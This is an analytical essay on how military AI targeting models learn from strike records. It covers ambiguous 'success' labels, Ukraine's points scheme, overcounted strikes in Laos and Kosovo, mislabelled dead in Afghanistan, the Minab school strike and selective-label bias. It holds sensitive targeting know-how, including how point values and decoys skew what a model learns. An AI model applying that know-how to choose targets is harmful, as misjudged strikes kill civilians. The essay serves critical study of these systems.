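The "unknown" option also has to be easy to use. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the right number whenever they rejected the AI's answer. Those participants rejected fewer answers and missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy was no lower. If "accept" takes one click and "unknown" opens a form, a busy operator has a reason to accept. But if "unknown" is the easiest answer, operators may use it for every difficult image. The model would then learn only from easy images unless someone with a better view labels the rest later.

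## What does a model learn from a strike recorded as successful?

A model trained on strikes recorded as successful learns to predict which attacks somebody will record as successful. How useful those predictions are depends on what "success" means in the records, and it can mean at least five different things.

| Meaning of success | A strike that falls short | Does video settle it? |
|---|---|---|
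| The weapon hit its aim point | jamming sends the drone into a field | usually |
| The weapon damaged the object | the charge explodes without piercing the tank's armour | often |
| The object was what the crew thought it was | the "tank" is inflatable | rarely |
| The strike was lawful | the tank's crew were surrendering | rarely |
| The strike helped the war effort | the enemy had already abandoned the tank | rarely |

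Damage is harder to judge than a hit because a tank with a ruined engine can look intact from above. Identifying what was hit is harder still, because the video shows the same exterior the crew saw before the strike. A decoy good enough to fool the crew will also fool the reviewer, unless the explosion tears it open.

The law judges an attack by what the attackers knew at the time and how much harm to civilians they expected, among other expectations, and video captures only part of that. *Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by two US Army lawyers, nonetheless makes a good case that Ukraine's points scheme encourages units to document their attacks, which gives investigators a permanent record and may deter crimes. But it only presumes that officials award points solely for lawful strikes, and it notes that a unit might choose not to submit questionable footage. A training set built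 from submitted clips could therefore lack the strikes that would teach a model most about lawfulness.

A database with a single field for "success" doesn't record these distinctions, so a hit on the tractor in the hypothetical hour of drone video could become a positive example of a target.

### Why a decoy can score higher than a tank

Suppose developers train a model to recommend which object to attack, and they label each past strike by whether the weapon hit. The model will learn how easy each kind of object is to hit. Decoys are often easy to hit because the enemy leaves them standing still where drones will find them.

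In an invented example, an object parked in the open has a 60 percent chance of being hit and a 10 percent chance of being a real tank. A half-hidden object has a 15 percent chance of being hit and a 90 percent chance of being a real tank. A model trained on hits would score the parked object four times as high as the half-hidden one.

The army wants to hit real tanks, so it should multiply the chance of a hit by the chance that the object is real. This gives 6 percent for the parked object and 13.5 percent for the half-hidden one, which reverses their ranking. But the chance that an object is real has to come from a source other than the record of hits.

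### How point values change the better target

Rewards also affect what a model learns, because they determine how much each success counts. As an example with invented success rates, suppose an attack on infantry inflicts one casualty half the time, while an attack on a tank destroys it 10 percent of the time and immobilises it another 5 percent. Each result earns the value that Petrov lists for it in Ukraine's ePoints.

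| Attack | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 20 | 5 |
| Soldier, at the old value of 6 | 0.50 × 6 | 3 |
| Soldier, at the new value of 12 | 0.50 × 12 | 6 |

Moving from the old value to the new one changes the better target from the tank to the soldier, although nothing about the drones or the enemy has changed. The switch happens at 10 points per soldier.

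A crew might still attack tanks at the new value because its commander asked it to. A model trained only to maximise points would choose infantry every time at these values. A small change in the hit rate could also reverse its choice. If soldiers dug in and the success rate against them fell from 50 to 40 percent, an attack on infantry would be worth 4.8 points and the model would switch back to tanks.

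Mistakes in verification affect the same calculation. If a drone hits a decoy 60 percent of the time and analysts mistakenly record one in four of those hits as destroyed tanks, attacking the decoy earns 6 points on average, one more than attacking a real tank.

In reality, points steer crews, and so what they film, but nobody has reported using points as rewards in training a model.

Points could still affect training through the choice of footage. According to Petrov's figures, two units earned about 18 percent of all points in May 2026. The defence ministry studies high-scoring units to identify good practice. If developers also favoured those units' videos, a detector would learn mostly from the terrain and enemy equipment in those units' sectors.

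In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) analyzes the scheme using Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Pilots may chase high-scoring targets that hardly matter to the battle, or send several drones at a target that another team is already attacking. Al-Majdalani presents these as risks and does not measure how often they happen. Because the hits in both cases would be real, checking the videos more carefully would not remove them from the database.

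### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Armed forces had trouble counting successful strikes long before they had AI. From 1968 to 1972, the US Air Force ran a series of campaigns called Commando Hunt against the roads through southern Laos that supplied North Vietnamese troops. Aircraft dropped microphones and vibration sensors along the routes, computers in Thailand processed the signals, and aircrews reported how many trucks they had hit.

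The claims rose from about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69 to 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). The exact claim for the last season was 20,926. But *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that intelligence analysts estimated only about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time. Both figures could be right only if American aircraft destroyed or damaged the equivalent of the whole fleet about once a month for nearly seven months.

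Most officials did not accept the total, and they disagreed about how much to subtract from it. It was technically possible, because North Vietnam imported new trucks and crews could hit the same truck again after it was repaired.

| Who | Discount | Trucks left from 20,926 |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign | none | 20,926 |
| Most US officials, according to Senate staff | about 30% | about 14,600 |
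| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 75% | about 5,200 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the 75 percent discount arbitrary, so the lowest figure isn't a measurement either. The magazine also cites the historian Eduard Mark, who found that North Vietnam's truck imports roughly matched the number of trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. This is weak support for the claims, because the imports may not all have been replacements. Nalty points out that North Vietnam may have ordered more trucks in 1971 to prepare for its invasion of the South, and that most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion began.

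The Air Force tried to check the claims with video. Its AC-130 gunships, which accounted for 12,741 of the trucks, recorded their strikes with low-light and infrared cameras. Photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits. The others may still have been real, because fires and explosions tended to blind the cameras. A strike on a truck full of ammunition might therefore produce a worse recording than one that barely damaged its target. If a developer discarded every unverified strike, the training set could lose some of the most destructive ones.

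Officers who served in the campaign also disagreed. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, said his crews counted a truck only if it exploded or burned. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in a control centre, called the totals "impossible to prove".

Even an accurate count of trucks would not have shown whether the campaign was working. The aim was to keep supplies from reaching South Vietnam, and Nalty cites very different estimates of how much got through. The Seventh Air Force first reported that only 11.7 percent of the cargo entering Laos in the 1970–71 season was neither destroyed nor used along the way. General William Momyer, one of its former commanders, later estimated that about a quarter reached the troops. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, suggested that more than two thirds of what started down the trail arrived,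 though he was discussing the whole interdiction effort. In March 1972, North Vietnam had enough supplies to launch a full invasion.

South Vietnam's figures were sometimes even less reliable. Its general staff told the president that a 1971 operation in Laos had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of ammunition. A wartime US Air Force study, republished by Project CHECO (2020), called this figure unreasonable because only 160,000 tons of supplies of all kinds had entered Laos during three entire Commando Hunt campaigns.

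### How many tanks did NATO hit in Kosovo?

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days to stop their violence against Kosovo's Albanian population. Afterwards, investigators could enter Kosovo and look for wrecks, which nobody had been able to do systematically in Laos. *Newsweek* later obtained some of their findings and published much lower counts than NATO's. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, compares the counts.

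| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the gap in the first column arises because the figures cover different things. According to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, NATO found 14 destroyed tanks and 12 destroyed self-propelled guns, a total of 26 vehicles in this category, so *Newsweek*'s 14 seems to cover only the tanks. NATO's 93 included both destroyed and damaged vehicles, according to the same answer.

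The rest of the gap depends on how NATO defined a "successful strike". An aircraft had to drop a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target, and at least two sources had to confirm it. Accepted sources included pilots' mission reports and cockpit video, so both could come from the same attack. They could confirm that a bomb had hit a tank-shaped object without providing independent evidence that it was a tank.

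The Independent reported what happened to the 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns when NATO's team examined them.

| Finding | Claims |
|---|---|
| wreck found on site | 26 |
| confirmed by multiple sources | 67 |
| same hit reported twice | 19 |
| impossible to confirm | 60 |
| decoy | 9 |

The nine decoys account for 5 percent of the claims, but the number of decoys hit could well be higher, since some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit them. A NATO pilot who briefed the investigators recalled in NDU Press (2019) that the number of decoys grew during the war, so later strike reports may have been less reliable than earlier ones.

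A developer who labelled all 181 reports as hits on armoured vehicles would include at least nine decoys and 19 duplicates. Keeping only the 26 confirmed by wrecks would avoid those errors but would also leave out every bomb-damaged vehicle that the Yugoslavs had driven away or repaired.

NATO argued that there were many such vehicles. Brigadier General John Corley, who led the assessment, said that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged equipment. *Disjointed War* gives reasons to doubt this. Inspectors found no drag marks, the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters, and towing away useless wrecks would have exposed them to further attack. The units that left Kosovo after the war also appeared to have plenty of undamaged equipment.

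The Air Force's defenders had a fair point that *Newsweek*'s source was not designed as a full count of Yugoslav losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* says the source was a working draft by one part of the inspection team, and the magazine's *True Blue* adds that the team's job was to study the effects of munitions. However, the draft's limited purpose doesn't explain where the missing wrecks went.

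Under an arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia reported having 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. The drop of nine is smaller than the number of tank wrecks NATO found, so the declarations can't reflect all wartime losses unless Yugoslavia replaced some tanks. They still fit better with a few dozen destroyed vehicles than with the Pentagon's first figures.

The worst mismatch was at Mount Pastrik, where B-52s had bombed Yugoslav troops. A pilot said at NATO's briefing that the attack had destroyed "quite a few vehicles", but the inspectors found no destroyed equipment there, or even fragments of any.

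General Wesley Clark, who commanded the operation, defended it by saying that NATO had never expected to destroy even half of the Yugoslav equipment and had succeeded by keeping it hidden and ineffective. An attack that destroys nothing can help if it keeps tanks off the roads, and a label based on damage would not record that benefit. But *Disjointed War* concludes that the bombing had little direct effect on the violence against Kosovo's Albanians, which NATO had set out to stop.

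### Operation Haymaker and the unidentified dead

The errors in Laos and Kosovo mostly involved vehicles. In Afghanistan, the US military had to decide how to record people it had killed without knowing who they were. Operation Haymaker was a special operations campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the country's northeast. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes leaked slides that compare its raids and airstrikes over five months in 2012. Each mission had one intended target, and the military called killing or capturing that person a "jackpot".

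| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |

The success rates are jackpots divided by missions, and by this measure airstrikes were clearly better. But they killed about eight people for every jackpot, while the raids killed two people in total and captured 61. A model trained to maximise the slide's success rate would learn to recommend airstrikes, because the measure doesn't count the other people killed or the loss of prisoners who could have answered questions.

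The slides recorded all 155 as "enemy killed in action". An intelligence source who had worked on such missions told The Intercept that this was the default label for men of military age unless evidence showed they were not enemy fighters. The source thought the strikes had mostly killed groups of men or teenage boys because the intended target might be among them. Some of the dead surely were fighters, but the label doesn't show how many, because the military applied it whether or not it knew that a person was a fighter.

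If the 155 include the 19 intended targets, the other 136 got the same label without being targets. Suppose 80 of those 136 were fighters. Then 56 of the 155 labels, or 36 percent, would be wrong. The errors would also share a pattern, since these men died because they were near someone on a list. A model that ranks people could learn to treat being near a suspect as a sign of being an enemy, and give higher scores to relatives, neighbours and shopkeepers. Nobody has reported that the military trained a model on Haymaker's records.

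The slides also show that a death could be recorded as an enemy kill before the dead man's identity was confirmed. In late 2012, a drone killed a man whom analysts believed to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The request to kill Munib had rated confidence between nine and ten out of ten. The strike report recorded one enemy killed, while confirmation that the man was Munib was still pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib the previous day. Either the announcement misdescribed the drone strike or the drone had killed someone else. A training set that copied the strike report would list the man as a confirmed enemy, although his identity is still unclear.

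Body counts were also a poor guide to whether Haymaker was achieving its purpose. According to one slide, eliminating the targets in one district would provide "demonstrable measures of success". Airstrikes killed 219 people over 14 months, but in its own assessment the military judged the loss of key al-Qaeda members "marginal" and said that strikes had killed about one al-Qaeda target a year, so the group could easily rebuild.

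### How well can outsiders check Ukraine's claims?

Ukraine requires at least two videos for each claim, which gives it better evidence than American commanders had in Laos. A second camera helps establish whether a drone hit and what damage it did. It does less to help identify the target, because a good decoy can look as real in two videos as in one.

Outsiders have struggled to check the results. The Washington Post could not independently verify videos that a Ukrainian brigade had submitted for points, which showed an April 2026 strike. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the newspaper that Russia's exact losses were hard to confirm, and noted that Ukraine's casualty reports combined the dead with the wounded, some of whom might return to fight. The October figures did separate the two.

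The defence ministry says drone strikes killed or seriously injured more than 320,000 Russian soldiers between January and mid-November 2026, Averre reports. While the fighting continues, nobody can inspect the sites as NATO's team did in Kosovo. The earlier truck counts are a reason for caution, but they aren't evidence that Ukraine's error rate is similar, because the two forces verify strikes so differently.

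### What outcome labels are good for

Strike results are still worth recording, partly because they can show which weapons don't work. In 1972, Major General Alton Slay, who oversaw operations for the Seventh Air Force, reviewed the munitions used in Laos. He found that bomblets from one common cluster bomb often failed to explode, and that an incendiary bomb was better at marking a target than destroying it. He also called the B-57G, a bomber rebuilt to hunt trucks at night, a "disaster", although the Air Force had credited a squadron of them with destroying 2,103 vehicles in the 1970–71 season. A military that looked only at claimed successes might have bought more of them.

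Some weapons make a successful strike look like a failure. Another cluster bomb scattered bomblets that could explode up to half an hour later, and from the air the flashes looked like gunfire. A crew that had silenced an anti-aircraft gun could therefore believe it was still firing. An automated system that labelled strikes from the same view could make the same mistake.

The enemy may also know things about a weapon that the attacker doesn't. Slay fully endorsed only one of the three types of mine used on the trail, a small one with long trigger wires. A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said his troops could easily clear these mines with grenades, thrown rocks or branches dragged on ropes.

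Outcome records are most useful when they include failures and the conditions of each attack. Otherwise, a weapon that crews use on easy targets will look better than it is, as in this invented comparison of two drones.

| Target | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicles | 56 hits in 80 attacks (70%) | 16 hits in 20 attacks (80%) |
| Moving vehicles | 6 hits in 20 attacks (30%) | 32 hits in 80 attacks (40%) |
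| All vehicles | 62% | 48% |

Drone B is better against both kinds of target, but drone A has the higher overall hit rate because crews mostly use it on parked vehicles. A model trained only on the totals would recommend the worse drone. Ukraine's newer mission reports could prevent this error because they cover both failed and successful missions.

Video also exposes false claims. Ukrainian reviewers can reject a claimed strike when the footage shows a miss, and the clip then becomes a useful example of failure for training a guidance model. The same clip may still be useful for training a detector, because it may show the tank clearly.

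Developers can keep these uses apart by recording each meaning of success separately. For one strike, they might record that the drone hit its aim point, that damage is probable, that nobody has confirmed what the object was, and that no lawyer has reviewed the attack. A guidance developer could use the clip immediately, but a detector developer would leave it out until someone established what the drone had hit, which might take weeks or never happen.

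## Do wrong strikes come back to the system as corrections?

No public source describes a wrong strike being entered as a correction in a targeting model's training data, although wrong strikes do come to light. Successful strikes reach a database much more easily because a drone films them, the crew logs them, and in Ukraine the unit earns points for submitting the video. When a strike hits the wrong target, the people who know are often survivors with no access to the database, and journalists or investigators may need months or years to establish what happened.

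Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. While US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

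The detector correctly identified a vehicle, so its label wouldn't need to change even if the military accepted Barakat's account. Any record of the vehicle as a valid target would need to change, but because the military rejected his account, there is no official finding to base that correction on.

### From a report of harm to a label

The fullest public account of how the US military handles such claims is *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a study that Congress ordered. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 officials, military planners, operators and NGO staff. They also collected more than 3,000 documents, including casualty assessments, investigation files and strike data, and analysed a random sample. They finished in February 2021, so the study describes practice before the reforms of 2022.

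A finding could in principle reach a training set at any of four steps.

| Step | What happens | What a developer could use |
|---|---|---|
| Report | a pilot, an imagery analyst or an outsider reports possible harm | a time, a place and an allegation |
| Initial assessment | staff compare the report with US operations in the area | a link to one strike |
| Credibility assessment | staff review video and other evidence | a yes or no on civilian casualties |
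| Investigation | a commander orders a fuller inquiry | the cause of the mistake |

Many reports never reach the last step. Staff can close a case at the initial assessment if they find no US action in the area. McNerney and colleagues also found that the military's records could be incomplete, so staff might reject a true report because nobody had logged the strike properly.

The official test in a credibility assessment is whether US operations more likely than not caused civilian casualties. McNerney and colleagues found that the military applied a higher standard than this, and that officials didn't consult outside sources enough before rejecting a report. A developer should therefore treat "not credible" as "unknown", not as confirmation that the target was valid.

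A "credible" finding can't simply be used as a negative label either, because an attack on a real tank can also kill a passer-by. Under the law of war, an attack that harms civilians can still be lawful. If a developer relabelled every target in a credible case as a non-target, a detector would learn to ignore some real tanks.

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know why each wrong strike happened, and usually only an investigation can establish that. But investigations varied widely in detail and often took a long time. Commands also shared them less widely because they carried a stigma of wrongdoing, and even people involved in a strike often never saw the results. An outside company that trains a detector would be even less likely to see them.

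### How much harm do military assessments miss?

Outsiders supply much of what the US military knows about the civilians it harms. A 2018 Joint Staff review, which McNerney and colleagues cite, found that the Pentagon learned of 58 percent of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017 through external reports rather than from its own pilots and analysts. The figure covers only casualties the Pentagon accepted, so it doesn't show how many the Pentagon missed.

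The 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa gives some idea of how large the gap may be. The US-led coalition assessed that it had probably caused 240 civilian casualties in 38 incidents. A group of organisations led by Amnesty International and Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, estimated between 774 and 1,600, more than three times the coalition's figure even at the low end. They used satellite images, local and social media reports, and three months of fieldwork.

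A 2021 New York Times review of Pentagon casualty files from the same war documented faulty intelligence and flawed procedures that repeatedly led to civilian deaths, according to RAND's commentary *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). The commentary argues that the Pentagon was also doing too little to learn from these failures. Its writers had worked on the study for Congress, so the commentary doesn't independently confirm that study's findings.

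Harm from airstrikes is especially hard to detect from the air when the strike hits a building, because people inside may not be visible before or after. Wrong strikes on buildings would then be missing from the training data more often than other wrong strikes. In an invented example, an army detects 60 percent of the wrong strikes it makes on open ground but only 10 percent of those it makes on buildings.

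| Place | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes found | Recorded error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 200 | 20 | 2 | 1% | 10% |
| Open ground | 800 | 20 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Strikes on buildings go wrong four times as often as strikes on other targets. But if developers count every strike without a recorded error as correct, a model will learn that buildings are the safer targets.

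### What happened to the 2022 reforms?

The Pentagon had trouble even assembling its own records. Michael McNerney, who led the study for Congress, told Army Times (2022) that his team called the data management "a hot mess". Staff saved spreadsheets to various shared drives and usually pieced the information together only when someone asked for it.

On 27 January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), Austin wanted a centre of excellence, better responses to victims, and standard processes for collecting data on civilian harm and learning from it. The finished plan contained more than a hundred actions, spread over fiscal years 2022 to 2025 (Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center, 2024).

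Standard records would have been a useful first step towards training labels. If every command identified strikes the same way, a developer could match a finding to the video and alerts from that strike. The parts of Austin's order that InterAction lists are about learning by the military in general and don't mention AI.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. The civilian casualty team at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one. Public reports don't make clear what remains of either office in late 2026, or whether the standard data processes are still in use.

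American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Suppose one in a hundred of the 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks led to a report of civilian harm, and each report took one person two working days to assess. Assessing all 130 reports would take one person about a year, or a team of ten a little over five weeks.

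### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Other counts are lower, but all exceed 100 deaths.

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound, and satellite images show that it was walled off from the compound at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had its own website and had been online for years.

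An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the military's official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

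That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. A more automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies.

The platform staff use to develop targets also had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, linking the databases might not have saved the school, because staff could have ignored the analyst's note too.

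A former Pentagon official quoted by Hürriyet Daily News blamed the strike on the Trump administration's staff cuts. The cuts may help explain why nobody rechecked the entry in 2026, but not why it was already out of date in 2019.

### Where the inquiry stands

Outsiders identified the United States as the probable attacker within days. On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran. The next day, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reported.

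CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) describes three standard stages of battle damage assessment. Military staff finished the first two within a week, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike. In the third stage, analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it.

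| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | an analyst flags changes at the site |
| 28 February 2026 | the missile hits the school |
| early March | staff finish two stages of the damage assessment |
| March | the Pentagon announces a formal investigation |
| April | investigators submit findings to Central Command |
| 19 May | Central Command's chief says the investigation is "coming to an end" |
| mid-July | a Pentagon official says it is still under way |
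| September | a UN mission publishes its own findings |

The May statement is from Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so that only a handful of officers could read them. One source said the third stage and the investigation could have run at the same time. A US official disagreed, saying that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that an independent body had to carry it out. The official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed further examination.

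Independence is a good reason to keep an inquiry away from the offices it is investigating, but a weaker reason to withhold a basic correction from commanders who were still launching strikes. Maven's early labellers included airmen waiting for a security clearance, and a similar team would not be able to see material that most officers couldn't read.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It rejected the idea that the missile had hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring base, according to Anzalone (2026) in the Antiwar.com article *UN Report*. That finding is compatible with the reports of outdated intelligence, because planners can deliberately target a building that they wrongly believe is military.

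A database could also list the strike as a success, since the missile seems to have hit the building that planners chose. The system could then train on the school as a positive example until someone corrected the entry.

### Did AI choose the school?

Nobody has publicly established whether AI helped choose the school. The Claude model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. In a letter on 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school and whether a human had verified the target. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Air Force Times reported on the letter later that month.

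In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people for giving Maven old data. They spoke in March, before investigators had submitted their findings. Their account fits the later reports about the database, but it doesn't explain what the software did with that data.

In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine's office (2026) wrote that the school had been on preselected lists of "verified targets". That makes it less likely that an AI model first proposed the building. But software could still have ranked it highly or suggested a weapon for it, and staff could have checked the target less carefully because they trusted the platform.

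It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

If the mistake came from the database, someone has to correct the entry, because retraining a model wouldn't fix it. A detector's correct outline of a building doesn't show who uses it, and a language model given an outdated entry will repeat the error however often developers retrain it.

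Retraining could spread the mistake, though. A model trained on old target lists to suggest new targets would learn from the school as an example of a military site. It might then give higher scores to other walled buildings near bases, some of which could also be schools.

Some targeting experts hope that AI will catch such errors. Software could compare target entries with public sources such as Google Maps and flag contradictions for a person to check. The school in Minab had a website, so this might have worked there if someone had acted on the warning.

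### What would a usable correction contain?

A developer first needs to know which strike the finding concerns and what went wrong, because different mistakes call for different corrections.

| Finding | What to correct |
|---|---|
| the drone drifted off course and hit a house | the guidance model's record of success |
| the "tank" was a tractor | the detector's label |
| a militant had given his phone to his son | the label for that person in the ranking model |
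| the building had become a school | the target database and every training set copied from it |
| the target was valid, but bystanders died | the estimate of expected harm, leaving the target's label alone |

The correction also needs a date. The label "naval compound" could be right for a 2012 picture of the Minab building but would be wrong for one from 2019. A developer who changed both labels would add a new error to the training set.

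Next, the developer has to find the model version used in the strike and its input data. Suppose version 4 of a detector misclassified an ambulance as an army truck, and the force now uses version 6. The developer needs the original image to test whether version 6 makes the same mistake, and a record containing only the words "vehicle, destroyed" is not enough.

The cause may also lie in the training data. Version 4 might have learned from 200 pictures of ambulances that someone had labelled as trucks. Adding one correctly labelled picture would help little while those 200 remained. Repeating the new picture hundreds of times could teach the model to recognise that one ambulance without helping it recognise others. The developer would need to find the mislabelled pictures, which requires a record of the examples used to train each version.

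Searching for similar errors can prevent more harm than correcting the original one. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 buildings in a target database have images more than five years old, and 60 of those 2,000 (3 percent) have changed use. Correcting the entry for a single school would leave 59 wrong entries. If each check took half an hour, ten people could review all 2,000 in two and a half weeks. The corrected entries would also give developers varied examples for training a model to notice when a building's use has changed.

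For most of this work, developers don't need an investigation's most sensitive contents. To correct the Minab entry, they need to know that the building was a school by 2019, not who overlooked the warnings or what officers said in interviews. Within weeks of the strike, journalists had published the evidence that it was a school.

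## What is missing from combat data?

Combat data includes the least information about places and people that nobody attacked. An army studies a site before striking it and often films it afterwards, but it may never learn what was inside a similar site that its analysts looked at and left alone. A model trained on struck sites will later have to score unstruck ones, and the two groups can differ in ways that no sensor recorded.

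### Why 90 percent can be right for past strikes and wrong for the next site

Suppose an army's dataset contains 500 walled sites that look alike on every recorded feature, such as size, traffic and distance from the front, and 200 of them are military. Analysts pick 100 of the sites to strike, using information that the dataset leaves out, such as what an informant said about a particular site. The army later establishes that 90 of those 100 were military.

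| | Sites | Military | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Not struck | 400 | 110 | 27.5% |
| All | 500 | 200 | 40% |

A model trained on the strikes sees only the first row, so it learns:

P(military | features, struck) = 90%

But to judge a site before anyone has decided whether to strike it, the army needs:

P(military | features) = 40%

Formally, this is the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the model as estimating how likely an outcome is in cases where a person has already predicted it.

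The 90 percent score would stay accurate if analysts kept choosing sites with the same inside knowledge and the model scored only their choices. It would be wrong if commanders used the model to find more targets among the remaining 400 sites. If they struck 100 of those, about 72 would not be military, although the model would have scored all 100 at 90 percent. Testing the model on past strikes held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem, because about 90 percent of those sites were military too.

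Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, met the same difficulty while advising a company that made small loans. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the company could check a model's advice to refuse loans its officers had approved, because it knew who had repaid them, but not the model's advice to approve loans the officers had refused. An army can likewise check whether a new model would have advised against a past mistake, but not whether the extra targets it suggests are real.

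A model can also go wrong on cases that people find easy. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year to investigate. In a test with partly artificial data, staff correctly dismissed a large group of calls, but a model trained only on the investigated calls rated many of them as too risky. This error didn't show up in its test scores on investigated calls. With the real data, the model's ratings mostly matched staff decisions on the calls they had confidently dismissed, so the error isn't inevitable.

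If analysts never strike hospitals, the strike data contains none, and a model trained on it might mistake a hospital, a large building with vehicles arriving all night, for a headquarters. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest adding the cases that people almost always reject to the training data as negative examples. This would work for hospitals, but it would mislabel some military buildings that analysts reject only because trees hide them.

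### Missing video and selective uploads

Some recordings are missing because they are routinely deleted. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book, reports that when Maven's developers tried to build a submarine detector, they discovered that the US Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data. Wiping every drive makes a dataset smaller without favouring one kind of mission over another.

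Strike video is more likely to go missing in a pattern than at random. In an invented example, drones make 200 attacks on vehicles in the open and 200 on vehicles under trees, and half the attacks in each place hit. A second drone gets usable video of most of the hits in the open but few of those under trees.

| Place | Attacks | Real hits | Hits with usable video | Recorded hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
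| Open ground | 200 | 100 | 90 | 45% |
| Under trees | 200 | 100 | 30 | 15% |

If developers count every attack without video as a miss, a model will learn that attacks in the open are three times as likely to succeed. It could then steer drones away from vehicles under trees. Leaving out the attacks without video would avoid the false misses, but a detector would be trained on three times as many vehicles in the open as under trees.

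Crews also choose what to submit, and ePoints give them no reason to upload a miss or an hour of empty fields. A detector needs that footage to learn not to flag tractors, ambulances and farmyards. Developers could get it from DELTA's live streams, which don't depend on anyone claiming points. Selective uploading is a greater risk for developers who work mainly from submitted clips, but no public source measures how much it affects Ukraine's training data.

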